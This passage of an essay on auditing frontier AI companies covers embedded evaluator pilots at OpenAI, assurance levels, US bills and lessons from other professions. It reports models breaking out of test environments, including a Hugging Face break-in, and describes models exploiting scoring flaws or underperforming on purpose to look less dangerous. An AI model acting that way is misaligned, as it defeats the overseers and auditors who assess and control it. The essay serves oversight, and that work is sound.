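METR and Transluce come closest to a back-check, because they will look for mistakes in OpenAI's assessments, while Goodfire's work is more like consulting. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices.

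Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. This right is an improvement on audits that leave readers to guess what the auditor could not see.

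Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did.

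OpenAI was not legally required to let these organisations in, and their work has only just begun. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. If the administration accepts this, a company could meet the accord's requirement for an outside auditor with an assessment too limited to reach a conclusion.

### What the six companies have disclosed

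OpenAI publishes more about its internal decisions than the accord's brief commitments require, so it is easier to criticise than a company that publishes less. Two sources allow a rough comparison of the accord's signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, though companies revise their policies often and some may have changed since. Mascellino names the signatories that had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

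| Company | Capability thresholds in METR's comparison | Incidents disclosed before the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Four cases of access to other organisations' systems |
| Google | Yes | None named |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | None named |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, including the Hugging Face break-in |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | None named |

Nvidia mainly makes chips, and its policy focuses on risks in particular fields, so the lack of thresholds matters less than it would at OpenAI. The last column is harder to interpret, because a company with no disclosed incidents may have contained its models better, but it may also have run fewer dangerous tests, failed to notice an escape or kept one private. The same problem arises with New York employers that have no published bias audit.

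Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were able to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and published their own reports on it. For other incidents, the public depends largely on what the companies choose to reveal. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for publication. If colleagues disagree about whether to publish it, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who also advise on whether a model is safe to release.

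## Which safeguards would keep AI assessments from becoming empty?

When a company decides what outsiders may see, readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor checked and how much she took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, a scale for showing this. It runs from a few weeks of testing to inspections strict enough to police a treaty between rival countries.

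| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
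| 3 | Everything, including the inner workings of all models, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and level 2 audits soon for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to level 2, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.005 percent of it on a $1 million audit.

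Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, mainly because an auditor at these levels must be confident that nothing important is missing. An employee can quickly switch off a safety feature or carry a model out on a USB stick. The auditor would also need constant access that doesn't expose trade secrets, and one promising tool for this had worked only on small systems. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

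Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would gain business from more auditing. But the scale lists what an audit at each level would miss, which is unusually frank for a proposal of this kind.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a company announces that its new model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, based on a test of 200 requests. The company adds that its safety team approved the release.

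At level 1, an auditor writes 200 requests of her own, and the model refuses 196 of them, or 98 percent. She can't say that the company is wrong, because a model that refuses 99 percent of such requests overall would refuse 196 or fewer out of 200 about one time in seven. Her main evidence that the safety team approved the release is the company's written statement.

At level 2, she can read some of the test logs and repeat the company's own test. She might find that staff ran five versions of the test and published the best score. A model that really refuses 98 percent of requests has about a 24 percent chance of scoring at least 99 percent on one test, but a 74 percent chance of doing so at least once in five. She can also check whether the model on sale is the one the company tested. From interviews and records, she may learn that the safety team approved an earlier version.

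She could still miss a serious problem elsewhere. If the company runs 20 systems and she examines five at random, she has only a 25 percent chance of picking the one whose filters somebody has switched off. If the company influences which five she sees, the chance may be zero. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole company. For example, a company may protect its public product well but leave the files that contain the model easy to steal.

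### Keeping the audit from becoming a form

Overly rigid audit rules encourage box-ticking, but companies can shop for a lenient auditor if the rules are too loose. Brundage and colleagues therefore want common criteria for what counts as evidence, but would let auditors choose their methods and widen an investigation when they find something odd. An auditor could also record in advance what she will test and which results would count as failure, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

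They also want findings to expire. A certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how customers reach it, and a major change to any of these would trigger a review. If a company changes its system every week, and each change has a 5 percent chance of making the audit wrong, the audit is more likely to be wrong than right after 14 weeks. After six months, it has about a 26 percent chance of still being correct.

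Expiry depends on somebody noticing the change. Boeing made MCAS more powerful without telling the FAA office that oversaw its work, and an AI company could fail to report a change in the same way. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic monitoring for this reason, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new audit.

They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would forbid fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes for more work from the same client still has a reason to be lenient. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor, as in Gujarat's reformed pollution audits.

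The small number of customers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Other professions often see a threat to an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of her fees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI companies at roughly five. An audit firm that worked only for those five, and equally for each, would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

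Finally, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer of auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. These checks matter because accreditation alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The overseer would need protection from political pressure, which the PCAOB has faced. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint its board and that it get its funding from several sources.

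### Should governments do the testing?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and the checks were expensive. Stein and colleagues think AI resembles these fields, and they recommend that public bodies run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access.

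Stein and colleagues compare how governments have divided the work, but they say they did not measure how effective each division is. They place aviation among the fields with heavy public involvement, although Boeing's own employees approved most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A public body can be formally responsible for an assessment while the company does most of it.

Brundage and colleagues prefer that most auditors be private, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. But public testers can be useful too. The paper cites tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

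The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with so few companies to examine, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. It also warns that a testing requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. A public tester would not depend on AI companies for fees, but with too few staff it might do little more than read their reports.

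### A board that keeps changing the test

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed audit standards can be harmful because AI changes too quickly. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to the paper, no internal audit of the model had tested for this, because people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do it. The paper proposes a permanent board to keep revising the standards.

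Such a board could make it harder for companies to prepare for a familiar test. But it would not detect anything itself, and AI companies might gain control of it, as other industries have done with their regulators. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that danger. They argue by comparison with fields such as accounting and nuclear power, and do not show that a standards board makes audits more accurate.

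They also want auditors to examine how a company builds its models, including its data and attitudes to safety, because some faults can't be seen in the finished product. English hospital inspectors also examined processes, but mostly by reading about them. An AI auditor would learn more by sitting in on a release decision than by reading the company's release policy.

### Evaluators inside the company

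An evaluator working inside an AI company can see problems early and ask staff what happens in practice. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard.

However, being on site is not enough. Government inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed years of corrosion. Auditors of clothing and toy factories reported slightly fewer violations when someone on the team had been there before. The FAA's representatives at Boeing also worked on site, but Boeing paid and managed them. Embedded evaluators would therefore need to work for an outside employer and probably rotate regularly, and someone else should repeat part of their work.

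### What the bills in Congress would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation scheme and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What companies would have to do |
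|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Submit to evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act combines embedded evaluators with the public testing that Stein and colleagues recommend. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, so companies would have more to lose from a careless assessment. "No industry gets to police itself," said Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office.

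Hashim and colleagues consider the bill, which has one Republican backer, the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The delay might at least give the government time to hire evaluators, without whom the requirement would mean little.

The MONITOR Act would stop a company from releasing an advanced model before its assessment was finished. It would also make a favourable result extremely valuable, which would increase the pressure on the testers. How much pressure they faced would depend largely on who chose and paid the verification organisations.

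The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, split the assessment between verification organisations and auditors. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, the verification organisations would judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if staff followed it. A separate auditor would certify that the company did follow it. This split is sensible because a company can ignore a good framework or follow a useless one. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Commerce Department official who would license and oversee the verification organisations.

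Supporters see the bill's flexibility as its main strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which endorsed the bill, told Capitol Releases that fixed rules would not work and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would. Competition can also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat when factories chose their auditors. The market would therefore need an overseer that repeats some of the verifiers' work.

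Other campaigners want the government to decide what is safe enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would still have a reason to please a company that might hire them again. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak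 AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

### Where the comparison with other professions fails

Michigan's intensive care units could count infections, and researchers could compare German banks' estimates with actual defaults. AI has few agreed measures of this kind. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that the usual assessments, such as fixed tests and internal demonstrations, reveal little about how a system performs in real use.

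Catastrophes are also so rare that years without one would be weak evidence that the assessments work. Regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as models reaching systems outside their test environments, but companies would then have a reason not to notice them.

AI systems also change much faster than most things auditors examine. A hospital inspected in March is still much the same in June, but an AI company may have changed its model, filters and tools several times by then. Each change can make an old finding wrong.

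Qualified auditors are scarce, and many of the best candidates own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company she examines, but would let people with recent ties to the company help with narrow technical tasks. They also suggest training academics, who have many of the necessary skills. If a law requires audits faster than people can learn to do them, companies will probably get certificates from auditors who don't know what to look for. The Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme also had too few assessors, even though its requirements were much more settled.

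The most unusual difficulty is that the AI model being tested can itself distort the results. In a pollution audit, the factory's managers can cheat, but the wastewater doesn't change in response to the inspection. A model may have seen the questions during training or learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring. It may also do badly on purpose, so that its abilities appear less dangerous than they are.

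Auditors can keep their questions private and run them where the company can't watch. They can also add distinctive text to a test, which would help them check later whether anyone had trained a model on it. These precautions work against a model that has seen the questions, but not against one that recognises the style of a test. To detect the second kind, auditors would have to examine the model's inner workings or check whether it behaves the same way in ordinary use.

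### What is easier to check in AI

Repeating a test is usually much easier in AI than in other fields. Two teams can examine identical copies of a model on the same day, so a change in the model cannot explain a difference between their results. At Mid Staffordshire, by contrast, conditions could have changed between the regulator's two visits.

Auditors can also run far more tests. With 200 requests, the auditor in the earlier example could not tell a model that refuses 99 percent from one that refuses 98 percent. With 5,000 requests, the better model would fail about 50 times and the worse one about 100 times, so the auditor would very rarely fail to tell them apart. Software can easily send the extra requests, although long tasks cost more to run and some answers need a person to judge them.

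Good records are also easier to keep. An AI company could send the log of every test straight to an auditor. A bad score would then reach the auditor without anyone having to decide to report it, unlike Boeing's simulator result. Staff could still run a test on a computer that keeps no log, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to account for a company's computing power. Even complete logs won't show whether managers pressed someone to approve a release, so auditors will still need to talk to staff.

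### Matching safeguards to causes of decay

Some of the safeguards below have good evidence from other fields, while others are only reasonable guesses.

| Cause of decay | Safeguard | Evidence from other fields | Status in AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors read documents instead of examining the work | Repeat tests and interview staff | Investigators on Mid Staffordshire's wards found what a document check had missed | Pilots under way at OpenAI |
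| Auditors depend on the company for work | Have someone else assign and pay them | Gujarat's audits became more accurate, though several rules changed at once | The White House accord lets companies choose; the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators |
| A score becomes a target | Keep tests private and change them often | Little direct evidence | A standards board is only a proposal |
| Staff neglect what nobody scores | Measure outcomes and let auditors widen their inquiries | Infections fell in Michigan, but without a comparison group | Few agreed outcomes to measure |
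| False declarations pay | Random checks, serious penalties and protection for people who admit mistakes | Random inspections reduced injuries; protected reporting revealed hazards in aviation | Fines are small in California and much larger in the EU |
| People explain away warnings | Give someone the authority to stop work until they resolve a hazard | Mostly testimony, such as that about the Nimrod | OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice |
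| Findings go out of date | Make certificates expire after major changes | Boeing's redesign of MCAS illustrates the danger but does not test the remedy | Proposed, with no agreed definition of a major change |
| Forms grow and people forget their purpose | Record why each question exists and remove those that no longer help | Testimony only | A standards board could do this |
| Models perform for the test | Examine their inner workings and compare tests with ordinary use | No close equivalent | Level 2 audits would include some of this work |
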